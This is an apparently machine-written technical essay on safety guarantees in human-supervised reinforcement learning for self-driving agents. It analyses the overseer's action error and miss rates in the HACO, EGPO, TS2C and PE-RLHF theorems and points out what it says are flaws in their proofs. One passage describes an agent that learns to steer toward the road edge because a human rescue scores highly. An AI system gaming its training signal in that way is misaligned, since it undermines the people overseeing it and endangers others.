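# Assumptions about the reliability of human experts who supervise AI training

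## How a human expert supervises a learning agent, and the two ways the expert can fail

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error while a person watches and, in the methods discussed here, steps in before an error does damage. Researchers have applied it to driving, robots and video games. The person is needed because a typical learning program avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result, as *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out. Some research groups also prove an upper limit on the harm that can occur during training. Their proofs rely on assumptions about how reliably the person notices danger and how well the person then acts.

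The arrangement is usually explained as a driving lesson, in which an instructor sits beside the learner, ready to take the controls. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on this comparison. The learner explores freely until a risky situation arises, and the instructor then averts the accident and shows the learner how to avert it.

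*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary, which fits the lesson well. The agent is the learner. At each short time step, it observes a state, which is the situation as its sensors detect it, including the car's speed and heading, the distances to nearby vehicles, and the way to the destination. It responds with an action, in this case a setting of steering, throttle and brake. The policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number, the reward, after every action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run.

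That total normally gives less weight to later events. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight, so an event t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same event now. Harm can be weighted the same way. Multiplying the expected failures at each step t by γ^t and adding up the results gives the discounted failure count, which the safety theorems limit. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train with γ = 0.99 in a simulator where an hour of human driving is about 36,000 steps, or ten a second. At that setting, a collision ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a collision a minute away counts about a quarter of one per cent as much.

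The instructor's counterpart is the overseer, a human expert who watches the agent and can replace its actions with their own, which is called a takeover or intervention. (The papers also call the overseer an expert, guardian, teacher or mentor.) An unsafe action is one that leads to a state the environment defines as a failure, such as a collision. Li and colleagues use this definition, so the overseer can be wrong about what is unsafe, and they hide the environment's classification from the learning algorithm. Saunders and colleagues instead call an action catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. This would include hitting a pedestrian but not driving too slowly. Under their definition the overseer can still make a mistake in the moment, but no outside standard could show their considered judgement to be wrong.

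### One step of supervised training

In Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a method by Li and colleagues, each training step begins with the agent drawing an action from its policy. The overseer, who watches a screen with hands on a steering wheel, decides whether to let the agent carry on. If not, the overseer presses a paddle beside the wheel and drives, and the simulator executes the overseer's action instead of the agent's. The program then stores the state, the agent's proposed action, whether a takeover occurred and, if so, the overseer's action. It updates the policy from this stored data.

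HACO trains the agent without a reward from the environment. When the human takes over, the update raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the action the human rejected. It also carries these estimates over to states where the agent drove without intervention. HACO encourages the agent to vary its actions within what the human tolerates, and it penalizes takeovers. Without the penalty, training can produce an agent that repeatedly steers for the edge of the road, because the human's rescue has a high estimated value. Peng and colleagues guard against this behavior by limiting how often takeovers may happen.

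What moves the car during training is therefore a mixture of two drivers. The papers call it the behaviour policy and write it as

π_b(a|s) = π_n(a|s) · (1 − I(s,a)) + π_h(a|s) · G(s)

Here π_n is the agent's policy (n for novice) and π_h the human's. I(s,a) equals 1 if the human would reject action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and G(s) is the total probability that the agent proposes an action the human rejects. In an invented example, a lorry brakes ahead, and the agent's policy gives probability 0.3 to braking and 0.7 to holding speed. The human rejects holding speed and, once in control, brakes with probability 0.95 and swerves with probability 0.05. The car then brakes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965 and swerves with probability 0.035. Safety during training depends on this mixture of the two policies, so even a very poor agent can train safely. In HACO's main experiment,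 the human supplied, on average, a little over a quarter of the 30,000 executed actions, in a session of about 50 minutes.

The formula assumes that the overseer judges each proposed action before the agent takes it. Saunders and colleagues came close to this with Atari games by slowing the game down; in Pong, the overseer took an average of 0.8 seconds over each observation. When a driving agent takes ten steps a second, the human doesn't judge each action separately. The human sees trouble building and reaches for the paddle to take over, some steps after the faulty action. This gap is called the intervention delay. Li and colleagues acknowledge it and design the cost of a takeover to account for it. Only the first step of a takeover incurs a cost, and that cost is small if the agent's action was already in a similar direction to the human's.

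### Acting wrongly, and failing to act

HACO's safety proof needs two numbers about the overseer. One is the action error rate, ε, an upper bound on the chance, per step, that the overseer's own action is unsafe. For example, a driving instructor might see a learner drifting towards a parked van and seize the wheel in time, but pull too hard and hit a cyclist on the other side.

The miss rate, κ, is an upper bound on the probability, at each step, that the agent's action is unsafe and the overseer lets it through. For example, a learner driver might pull out of a side road into the path of a motorcycle while the instructor is checking the other direction. The instructor's own driving skill doesn't help in this case, because the instructor never touches the controls.

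Both bounds have to hold in every state, not just on average. If an instructor drives flawlessly in daylight but badly on ice, ε is set by their driving on ice. Even a small ε can allow many errors when each step lasts a tenth of a second. At 36,000 steps an hour, an ε of 0.001 allows for 36 unsafe actions per hour of human driving.

A miss occurs when the agent proposes an unsafe action and the overseer does not take over. Let p, the unsafe-proposal rate, be the chance per step of such a proposal, and let m, the conditional miss probability, be the chance that the overseer does not take over, given such a proposal. The chance of a miss in any one step is then m × p, and κ is a bound on that product. If the agent proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 steps and the overseer overlooks one such proposal in five, the product is 0.0002. If the agent made unsafe proposals ten times as often,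 the product would be ten times as large, even with the same overseer. Li and colleagues describe κ in words as the chance that the expert fails to intervene when the agent produces an unsafe action, which a reader could easily take to mean m. In the example, m is 0.2, which is 1,000 times the product.

Late takeovers do not fit neatly into either kind of failure. An action counts as unsafe only if the very next state is a failure, so the earlier mistake that led to it may not count. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues note, the critical error behind a lost point can lie hundreds of frames back, and nothing done at the last moment helps. They considered only catastrophes that an overseer could still avert just beforehand. Driving has some catastrophes that can be averted at that point and some that cannot. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that when an automated expert with near-perfect test performance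 received control in states shortly before a takeover, roughly 30 per cent of cases were still heading for a collision. Late timing was one of the causes, alongside the expert's narrow choice of manoeuvres and a mismatch between what the expert and the agent could see. In the formal scheme, such a crash falls under ε because the overseer was in control when it happened, although more driving skill might not have prevented it.

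Neither rate covers the false alarm, a takeover when the agent's action was fine. A false alarm wastes the overseer's effort and training data. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In *Improving While Deployed*, they warn that drivers may take over when the system's plan was reasonable, and that a model trained to copy them then unlearns a good manoeuvre. The safety accounts leave out false alarms, which is partly justified because an overseer who takes over at every step has a κ of zero, although the agent then never gets to try anything. Saunders and colleagues deliberately accepted false alarms when they trained a classifier to imitate the overseer, because they wanted it to miss as little as possible. But false alarms can also reduce safety, because they replace a harmless action with a human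 one, which is unsafe with a probability of up to ε.

### Why a rating afterwards is a different job

People can guide a learning agent without supervising it in real time. In training from human preferences, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez link to ChatGPT, people compare or rank finished pieces of behaviour, and the agent learns from their judgments. Li and colleagues call this involvement passive and object that it leaves the agent unprotected while it explores. They also think it is not enough for a human to stop the episode when danger approaches, because a real car on a real road cannot be reset on the spot.

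Human errors are easier to repair in ratings than in live oversight. A wrong rating spoils a piece of training data, but someone can correct it later. After an early version of their classifier failed, Saunders and colleagues went back through the 20,000 frames it had learned from and spent 20 minutes correcting the labels. When a live overseer misses a dangerous action, the harm can happen in the same second, and correcting the label helps only the next run. Live oversight prevents harm that ratings cannot, but it depends on attention at every moment of training, whereas a rater can pause and look again.

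### Where the two assumptions come from

Saunders and colleagues started this line of work in 2017 without assuming any error rates. Two of them acted as overseers, watching every frame for about four and a half hours and replacing catastrophic actions with safe ones, before a classifier took over. In 2021, Peng and colleagues replaced the human with a program. Their guardian consists of a trained driving policy and a switch, which allows the agent's action if the trained policy would choose it with at least a set probability. They assumed only ε, the rate of unsafe expert actions, because the rate of missed interventions follows from ε and the switch's threshold. In 2022, Li and colleagues put a human in the guardian's place and removed the switch. A person's threshold can't be known, which is probably why they had to assume the miss rate, κ, separately. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024),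 in *HAIM-DRL*, kept both rates but defined the first more narrowly, as the chance that the expert produces an unsafe action "after takeover", when such errors are most likely. In their experiments, they required that the expert fail no more than once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used the same loop and behaviour policy to train a real vehicle, and they note that continuous oversight burdens the operator.

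Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez make a stronger assumption. They write that human takeover guarantees zero violations of the safety constraints, provided that the human can always supply the right action, which means ε is zero. The guarantee also requires κ to be zero, because the human has to notice the violation before supplying the right action, but they don't state this condition. They do doubt the method, but on the grounds that it would take a prohibitive amount of human time in complex environments.

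Huang and colleagues rely on perfect human experts but suggest that later work relax this assumption. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, assumes that human corrections vary in quality. In practice, though, current systems generally still leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to take over and produce the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). Its remedy gives those jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as the last safeguard.

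## What the theorems prove from the two error rates

The safety proof for human overseers is adapted from an earlier proof for a software guardian, and most of the steps are the same. Peng and colleagues wrote the earlier proof for their method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). Their proof requires only the action error rate, ε.

### How a program's miss rate follows from its error rate

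Steering and throttle vary continuously, so EGPO's expert, a trained driving policy, has zero probability of picking any one exact setting. The policy instead gives a density, E(a|s), which is the probability near action a per unit of volume in the space of possible actions. The probability that the expert picks an action in a small region around a is roughly the density times the region's volume.

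The switch tests only for resemblance to the expert, not for danger. It lets the agent's action through if the action's expert density is at least η, a threshold the designers set. Otherwise the program draws an action from the expert and carries that out.

That is enough to limit the misses. Suppose the expert's action is unsafe with probability at most ε in every state, and let U be the total volume of unsafe actions that the switch would let through in a given state. The expert's density is at least η at each of these actions, so the expert picks one of them with probability at least η × U. The expert picks unsafe actions of any kind with probability at most ε, so η × U ≤ ε, and U is at most ε/η. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the unsafe actions that get past the switch fill a volume of at most 0.01.

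Peng and colleagues then use ε/η as a limit on the chance that the agent takes such an action, which makes it the program's miss rate. Their theorem is

V_b ≤ ε/(1−γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK'/(1−γ))

Here V_b is the discounted failure count under the behaviour policy, and K' is the largest volume, over all states, of the actions to which the expert gives a density of at least η. Inside the brackets, the 1 accounts for the expert's own errors and 1/η for the misses. The K' term covers failures that the expert might commit later, from states the agent led to. Because ε multiplies every term, an expert who made no errors would keep training free of failures whatever the agent proposed. Raising η tightens the limit but lets the agent explore less.

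For ε = 0.001, η = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and K' = 1, the formula gives 0.1 × (1 + 10 + 99) = 11. Nine-tenths of that comes from the K' term, which can be avoided with a simpler argument.

### Why a human overseer needs a second assumption

Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial with a human guardian, who took over whenever they felt it necessary, and they describe EGPO as directly applicable to human overseers. The training method is, but the theorem is not. The guardian program lets an unsafe action through only if it might well have chosen that action itself, so its miss rate, κ, is linked to its own error rate, ε. A person may let through an action they would never take themselves, so we can't infer their κ from their ε, however small ε is.

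Li and colleagues therefore make two assumptions for HACO. Let C(s,a) equal 1 if action a leads from state s to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. As before, I(s,a) equals 1 if the overseer would reject the action, and π_h is the human's policy. Then, for every state s:

Assumption 1: E[C(s,a)] ≤ ε, for a drawn from π_h

Assumption 2: ∫ [1 − I(s,a)] · C(s,a) da ≤ κ

E here means the expected value, so Assumption 1 limits the probability that the human's action is unsafe. In Assumption 2, the product under the integral equals 1 only for actions that are unsafe and that the overseer would tolerate. The integral adds up the volume of those actions. From these assumptions Li and colleagues derive

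V_b ≤ 1/(1−γ) · [ε + κ + γε²K'/(1−γ)]

K' is now the overseer's tolerance, meaning the largest volume of the action space that the overseer would allow in any single state. Li and colleagues note that K' grows if the overseer lets the agent explore more freely.

### The proof, step by step

The proof first bounds the failures of the human driving alone. The chance of failure at each step is at most ε, and the discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). The human's expected discounted failure count, V_h(s), is therefore at most ε/(1−γ) from any starting state s. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1.

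Next, Li and colleagues compare the human alone with the mixture of human and agent. They use the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 and which breaks the gap between two policies into one-step comparisons. Each comparison uses a quantity called the advantage:

A_h(s,a) = C(s,a) + γV_h(s') − V_h(s)

where s' is the state that follows. The advantage is the change in the discounted failure count if the car takes action a now and the human drives from then on, compared with the human driving from the start. The name comes from settings where the count is of rewards; with failures, a positive advantage is bad news.

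In an invented example, a human starting from the present state would have a count of 0.05. The agent closes the gap to the car ahead, and a human starting from the new state would have a count of 0.08. There has been no collision, so C is 0 and the advantage is 0.99 × 0.08 − 0.05, or about 0.03. The action has made the human's job riskier, although it is not unsafe under the formal definition.

The lemma states that

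V_b = V_h + 1/(1−γ) · E[A_h(s,a)]

where the average runs over the states that human and agent together visit, with discounting, and the actions they carry out there.

In any state, either the overseer has taken over or the agent's action has gone through. After a takeover the action comes from the human's own policy, and the human's average advantage over themselves is zero. Takeovers therefore drop out of the comparison, leaving the agent's tolerated actions. With π_n for the agent's density, and each integral running over the tolerated actions only, their contribution is

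∫ π_n(a|s) C(s,a) da + γ ∫ π_n(a|s) V_h(s') da − ∫ π_n(a|s) V_h(s) da

The integral containing C is the chance that the agent acts unsafely and the overseer lets it happen. Li and colleagues bound it by κ, citing Assumption 1, though the step uses Assumption 2. The integral with V_h(s') covers failures the human would go on to commit after the agent's action. Because V_h is at most ε/(1−γ), they bound this integral by γεK'/(1−γ). The subtracted integral covers failures the human would have committed anyway. Li and colleagues drop it because it can only lower the total.

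The average advantage is then at most κ + γεK'/(1−γ). Putting this into the lemma, with ε/(1−γ) for the human alone, gives

V_b ≤ ε/(1−γ) + 1/(1−γ) · [κ + γεK'/(1−γ)]

### Two faults in the printed algebra

The last step takes out the common factor 1/(1−γ), which leaves ε + κ + γεK'/(1−γ) in the brackets. Li and colleagues print ε² there instead of ε, both in the last line of the proof and in the statement of the theorem, but nothing in the step introduces a second factor of ε. The paper on HAIM-DRL, the later driving method that keeps both error rates, repeats the derivation in different symbols and has the same unexplained ε². EGPO's proof has a single ε throughout.

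The square makes greater tolerance appear to have little effect on the limit. With ε = κ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, raising K' from 1 to 4 raises the printed limit from 0.21 to 0.24. Once the error is corrected, the same change raises the limit from 10.1 to 39.8.

The other fault is in Assumption 2, which measures a volume of actions regardless of how likely the agent is to choose them. Li and colleagues convert that volume to a probability by dropping the agent's density from the integral, which is valid only if the density never exceeds 1. Densities can be much higher. Suppose steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, and the agent's choices on each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The peak density is then about 16, so the chance of a miss could be up to 16 times the volume. HACO discourages such concentration by rewarding the agent for varying its actions, but it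 does not cap the density.

The theorem fails in an extreme case where the overseer never acts unsafely but would tolerate, in every state, a small patch of unsafe actions with a volume of 0.001. Both assumptions hold, with ε = 0 and κ = 0.001, so the theorem limits the discounted failure count to 0.1. But an agent that always acts inside the patch fails at every step, which gives a count of 100.

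Changing the units doesn't help. If both controls ran from −10 to 10, every density would be 100 times smaller and might satisfy the condition, but every volume would be 100 times larger, and so would κ and K'. EGPO's proof needs the same condition because Peng and colleagues also replace the agent's density with 1. They describe the expert's density as a probability between 0 and 1, which is correct only when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game. In that case, no action has a probability above 1, volumes become counts of actions, and the objection no longer applies.

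Checking the published algebra reveals both faults, and neither affects the training method or the experimental results. As of February 2026, the preprint's public record lists only the version Li and colleagues posted on 17 February 2022, so there is no corrected proof there.

### A shorter argument

The density problem goes away if κ limits the probability that matters, which is the chance, under the agent's own policy, that it acts unsafely and the overseer lets it through:

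∫ π_n(a|s) · [1 − I(s,a)] · C(s,a) da ≤ κ

This is the miss rate in the sense of a joint chance, m × p. With this definition, the lemma is unnecessary too. A step can end in failure because the overseer let an unsafe action through, which has a probability of at most κ. Or the overseer took over and acted unsafely, which has a probability of at most ε. Each step therefore fails with probability at most ε + κ, and adding up the discounted steps gives

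V_b ≤ (ε + κ)/(1−γ)

The table compares this direct bound with the printed formula and its corrected form, for ε = κ = 0.001 and K' = 1. The bottom row gives the highest possible count, which is that of a car that fails at every step.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bound | 0.2 | 2 |
| HACO formula as printed, with ε² | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| HACO formula corrected, with ε | 10.1 | 1,001 |
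| Failure at every step | 100 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99 the corrected formula is about 50 times the direct bound, and at γ = 0.999 it exceeds the largest possible value, so it carries no information. The formula is loose because the proof omits a subtracted integral. Without that integral, every tolerated action adds all of the human's expected future failures, up to 0.099 at γ = 0.99, without subtracting the nearly identical total the human already faced one step earlier, so the same expected failures are counted repeatedly.

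The direct bound also shows that the printed theorem is true once κ has the corrected meaning, because the theorem's formula with ε² is never smaller than the direct bound. The printed proof doesn't establish this. EGPO's limit also shrinks, to ε(1 + 1/η)/(1−γ), if the agent's density stays at or below 1. In the earlier example, the limit falls from 11 to 1.1.

Because the direct bound does not include K', it implies that an overseer who allows a wide range of driving styles but still stops every unsafe action adds no risk by being permissive. Permissiveness may even reduce risk, because the human's own errors count only on steps where the human drives. If G is the chance of a takeover in a given state, the failure chance there is at most κ + Gε, which is lower than κ + ε whenever the agent keeps the controls some of the time. Permissiveness does harm only when the overseer allows unsafe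 actions, which κ already counts.

The shorter argument also requires weaker assumptions about the human. HACO fixes I(s,a) at 0 or 1, which assumes that a person always reacts the same way to the same action in the same traffic. In practice, attention varies, and a driver may respond to the same swerve by taking over one time and not the next. The shorter argument's direct bound allows I(s,a) to be any probability between 0 and 1. It also needs ε only for actions after a takeover, which is how HAIM-DRL defines ε. The longer proof considers the human driving alone from every state the agent reaches, so it requires the human to be reliable there whether or not a takeover occurs.

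### What the failure count measures

V_b is an expected count, although the papers call it a cumulative probability of failure. It can reach 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at HACO's setting, while a probability can't exceed 1.

V_b at γ = 0.99 is the expected number of failures in a drive that has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step. Such a drive lasts 100 steps on average, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. The chance of at least one failure can't be larger than the expected number, so a limit of 0.2 means that at most one such drive in five contains a failure. A limit of 10.1 allows a failure in every drive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) instead uses the probability that a stretch of a given number of steps contains a violation.

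Discounting suits the mathematics of reinforcement learning better than it suits safety. A collision in the fortieth minute of training is as bad as one in the first, but at γ = 0.99 it has practically no weight. The direct argument works just as well without the discount:

expected failures in T steps ≤ T(ε + κ)

This result holds even if failures come in clusters, for instance during a spell of inattention, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. For HACO's training run of 30,000 steps, if both error rates are 0.001, the expected number of failures is at most 60. Using the takeover record lowers this limit to 30,000κ + 8,316ε, or about 38, because the human drove for 8,316 of those steps on average.

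The formula also gives a lower bound on the combined error rate when the number of failures is known. Li and colleagues report an average of about 30 safety violations per training run, over three runs. If that average is typical and each violation was a single unsafe step, ε + κ must have been at least about 0.001. To expect fewer than one failure in a run of this length, the two rates together would have to stay below 1 in 30,000. At ten steps a second, that is one error in 50 minutes. The 0.2 in the table seems reassuring mostly because it covers only about ten seconds of driving.

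### Which miss rate goes into the formula

The direct bound requires the joint probability, m × p, but Li and colleagues' wording suggests the conditional miss probability, m. Their printed integral measures a volume, so it equals neither probability.

In the earlier example, m was 0.2 and the joint chance was 0.0002. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the direct bound is 0.12. Someone who took κ to mean m would use 0.2 instead of 0.0002 and get 20.1. That bound is still valid, since m × p is never larger than m, but it would make a tolerable arrangement look hopeless.

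The opposite mistake, applying a joint rate measured with one agent to another, is more dangerous. If an early, clumsy agent makes an unsafe proposal in one step out of 20, the joint rate with the same overseer is 0.01, and the direct bound rises to 1.1. HACO changes the agent's policy throughout training, so κ has to be large enough for the worst of those policies. A rate measured in the last ten minutes, with a competent agent, is a poor estimate of the rate in the first ten.

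As training goes on, p should fall, and the overseer may grow less watchful because there is less to catch. The joint rate can still fall. For example, if p falls a hundredfold while m triples from 0.2 to 0.6, their product falls by a factor of about 33. But the overseer would then miss most of the agent's errors, and would offer poor protection if a software update or an unfamiliar road pushed p back up.

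When the overseer leaves after training, m becomes 1, so the failure rate is p. The theorems set no limit on p. They cover harm during supervised training, but not how safely the agent drives on its own.

The two error rates also have different denominators. κ is a probability per training step, whoever is driving, while ε is a probability per step on which the human drives. A human who drives for a quarter of the training steps with ε = 0.002 contributes at most 0.0005 unsafe actions per training step. In this example, comparing ε directly with κ to decide whether to train overseers in driving or in vigilance would overstate the driving errors fourfold.

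### What "for all states" demands

The theorems' strongest assumption about the overseer is that both error rates hold in every state. The overseer doesn't choose the state in which they take over. The agent may have left the car going too fast or in the wrong lane, and the overseer must act safely from there with probability at least 1 − ε.

An ordinary driving record doesn't measure this. Li and colleagues recorded an hour of expert driving in the simulator. The human reached the destination in 98 per cent of episodes, with an average of 0.16 safety violations per episode. In those episodes, though, the human's own earlier choices had led to each situation, and a careful driver who is in control throughout rarely has to recover from someone else's mistake.

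Suppose a driver's actions are unsafe with probability 0.0002 in ordinary traffic and 0.02 in emergencies that the agent has created. If one in ten takeover steps occurs in such an emergency, the average over takeover steps is about 0.0022, eleven times the ordinary rate. The theorem requires the worst-case rate, 0.02. It assumes that people perform well in such emergencies, which experiments would have to test.

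Taken literally, Assumption 1 can't hold in any realistic driving task. A fast-moving car a tenth of a second from a stationary lorry will hit it whatever anyone does. Every action there leads to an unsafe state, so ε would have to be 1. The assumption is workable only if it is limited to states that training can reach, and if none of those states makes every action unsafe. This depends partly on the road and the agent, though the theorem presents it as a property of the human.

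Assumption 2 doesn't close this gap, because the action that made the collision unavoidable may have come several steps earlier, in which case the formal definition counts that action as safe.

One repair is to count entering an inescapable state as a failure in itself. The shorter argument then works for the first such entry, and the chance of one within T steps is at most T(ε + κ), with both rates redefined to match. This bound is on a true probability, and it requires the rates to hold only in states from which rescue is still possible. But the overseer now has to recognize danger before it is obvious and will presumably miss more of it, so the redefined κ is likely to be larger.

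The joint reading is also much less lenient when the rates must hold in every state. Suppose an agent hasn't learned about one kind of junction and always pulls out in front of traffic there. In that state p is 1, so the joint miss chance equals m. For κ to be 0.001 in all states, the overseer would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 such errors, however rarely the junction appears in training.

A less demanding version uses an average instead of the worst case. The expected number of failures in T steps is at most the sum, over those steps, of the average of κ(s) + G(s)ε(s), where κ(s) and ε(s) are the rates in state s and G(s) is the chance of a takeover there. A rare junction then counts only in proportion to how often the car reaches it. The average must be taken over the states that this agent and this overseer visit together, and the human's part, G(s)ε(s), gives the most weight to states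 where takeovers are common. An average over the human's own driving, or over a test with a different agent, would cover the wrong states.

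## Guarantees that assume less, or something different, about the overseer

Several researchers have looked for guarantees that hold even when the overseer is mediocre, or that don't depend on the overseer noticing danger. Their theorems replace the two assumptions behind the ε and κ bound with others, some weaker and some just as demanding.

### Taking over on long-run value

EGPO's guardian program takes over when the agent picks an action that the program's own driving policy would be unlikely to pick, even if the agent's action is better. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slower one. The agent tries to overtake but the cautious teacher would keep following, so if the teacher takes over whenever they disagree, the car never overtakes.

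Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), is meant for teachers that drive only moderately well, or badly. The teacher is again a trained program, but it judges the agent's action by its long-run consequences. Let V_t(s) be the discounted reward to expect if the teacher drives from state s onwards. Let Q_t(s,a) be the reward to expect if the car first takes action a and the teacher drives after that. The teacher takes over when

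V_t(s) − E[Q_t(s,a)] > d

where E averages over the actions the agent might choose and d is the loss the designers will tolerate. (The paper calls this threshold ε, which here already stands for the action error rate.) If pulling out to overtake promises about as much reward as staying behind, the agent keeps the controls.

Theorem 3.4 in the paper limits how much reward this freedom can cost:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_t) − (1−β)d/(1−γ)

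J is the expected discounted reward, π_b is the mixture of agent and teacher that drives during training, and π_t is the teacher alone. β lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of intervention. As in HACO's proof, the performance difference lemma shows that only the steps on which the agent drives contribute to the difference in J between π_b and π_t. The loss on each of these steps is at most d, because the teacher would have taken over if it were larger, so the discounted sum of the losses is at most d/(1−γ).

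The factor (1−β) is wrong as printed. The proof requires β to be the unweighted share of steps on which the teacher drives, but Xue and colleagues weight that share by how far the two policies differ. Suppose the policies differ completely in half the states, where the teacher drives, and a tenth as much in the other half, where the agent drives and loses exactly d at each step. The weighted β is then about 0.91, so the theorem caps the loss at about 0.09 × d/(1−γ), but the true loss is 0.5 × d/(1−γ). Omitting the factor gives a valid bound, and the paper's appendix omits it when restating the theorem. With the published settings, d = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, this valid bound is 120 points of discounted reward, six times the bonus for reaching the destination.

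Corollary 3.5 turns this into a statement about safety. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, w points for each crash or departure from the lane, and applies the same takeover rule to the combined score. Without the faulty factor, the result is

C(π_b) ≤ C(π_t) + d/(w(1−γ)) + [J(π_b) − J(π_t)]/w

C is the discounted failure count. (The appendix adds the penalty where it should subtract it, but the corollary follows once the sign is corrected.) The first term includes all of the teacher's own failures. If the teacher acts unsafely with probability up to ε at each step, this term can be as large as ε/(1−γ), the same as for a human driving alone. The corollary contradicts the abstract, which describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's performance.

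The last term allows more failures when the agent earns more reward than its teacher. In an invented example with w = 100, d = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the tolerated loss contributes 1.2 failures, and earning 50 points more than the teacher allows up to another 0.5. A teacher with ε = 0.001 contributes up to 0.1, and one with ε = 0.01 contributes up to 1. Raising w shrinks every term except the teacher's own failures. It also makes the teacher stricter, because the teacher takes over when an action gains no reward and adds more than d/w expected failures.

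These formulas have no miss rate because a program applies the rule at every step and the theorem treats its value estimates as exact. In practice, TS2C learns these estimates from 50,000 warm-up steps in which the teacher drives with random noise added to its controls. It averages the estimates of ten networks and also hands control to the teacher when they diverge. An error that all ten networks share would not show up as divergence. If the estimated gap is wrong by up to e, d in both bounds becomes d + e. The corollary also leaves out the warm-up, when a poor teacher is driving with noisy controls.

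Xue and colleagues made teachers of high, medium and low quality by saving one driving policy at different stages of its training. They trained agents on 100 scenes in the MetaDrive driving simulator, tested them on 50 others, and repeated each run four times. TS2C agents' performance levelled off within 200,000 steps with every teacher, and they outperformed the medium and low teachers. Agents trained with EGPO under those two teachers did much worse and had more crashes and lane departures during training. The disagreement rule performed better in one of three additional robot-control tasks, balancing a pendulum. Xue and colleagues explain that the pendulum has only one control, so a good action is never far from the teacher's.

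TS2C agents can outperform a poor teacher because they also learn from the environment's reward, which HACO agents don't receive. The method therefore depends less on the teacher and more on the reward. If the reward omits a hazard, the teacher's value estimates omit it too, and neither the teacher nor the agent has a reason to avoid it. Xue and colleagues identify the need for a reward as the method's limitation. They used only programs as teachers. A person could try to apply the same rule by eye but would sometimes be too late, so the miss rate would matter again.

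### A driving model behind the human

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, keep the human overseer and protect against bad actions after the human takes over. Their method, PE-RLHF, builds on HACO and on HAIM-DRL, which all three helped to develop. It adds a conventional traffic model with two parts. One sets the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. The other changes lane when the expected gain in acceleration, after allowing for the effect on drivers behind, exceeds a threshold.

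When the human takes over, both the human and the traffic model propose an action, and a group of trained networks estimates the long-run value of each. The car carries out the human's action if its estimated value is higher by at least a set margin (0.5 in the experiments). Otherwise it carries out the model's. In the paper's illustration, a human swerves correctly around a roadblock but then drifts towards the edge of the road, when the model's action scores higher and replaces the human's.

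The theorem compares the human driver, the traffic model, and a hybrid that always takes the better of their two actions. It states that the hybrid's expected reward equals the larger of the other two, and so never falls below the model's. The proof works backwards from the last decision, where the hybrid takes the action with the higher reward. At each earlier decision, the hybrid takes the better action and, by the previous step of the proof, does at least as well as either driver afterwards. This proves that the hybrid's expected reward is at least as large as the other two, but not that it equals the larger one. A hybrid can beat both drivers, for instance if the human is better on the first half of a route and the model on the second.

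The floor applies only after the human takes over. If the human overlooks an unsafe action, the agent carries it out and the traffic model is never consulted. In the ε and κ bound, the backup can lower ε but does not change the overseer's vigilance. The paper also claims the floor for the trained agent, but this does not follow, because the theorem is about the hybrid driver.

The proof also assumes that the system knows how valuable each action is if the hybrid drives from then on. The actual networks learn these values from a warm-up in which a skilled human or a trained expert policy drives, so they estimate how well things would go if that expert continued. Approaching a roadblock at speed may score well because the expert would have changed lanes in time, although the driver now in control might not. In HACO the human's decision is final, but here a wrong estimate can make the car reject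 the human's correct intervention in favour of the model's worse action.

Huang and colleagues express their lower bound on performance in terms of reward, which increases with progress, speed and arrival, while the simulator counts collisions separately. They cite an earlier result that expected reward can serve as a measure of driving safety, but that holds only as far as the reward penalizes danger.

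A floor on performance is also only as good as the model that provides it. Driving alone, the traffic model completed 31 per cent of test drives, with 0.49 safety violations per drive, while the human demonstrator completed all of them, with 0.03 per drive. The model often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles, traffic cones and roadblocks, and it often reacted too late when another car cut in. A human is likely to take over in exactly these situations, so the model would have to handle them competently to be useful as a backup, and its average driving record doesn't establish that it can.

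The tests with weaker human feedback nevertheless support the method. Huang and colleagues compared professional overseers, who had spent at least 20 hours in the simulator, with amateurs, who had spent less than one hour. Each training run lasted 30,000 steps.

| Method and overseer | Steps driven by human or backup | Violations during training | Test drives completed | Violations per test drive |
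|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, amateur | 48% | 165.5 | 75% | 1.88 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur | 29% | 35.2 | 83% | 0.77 |
| HACO, professional | 31% | 36.6 | 82% | 1.45 |
| PE-RLHF, professional | 26% | 16.6 | 85% | 0.47 |

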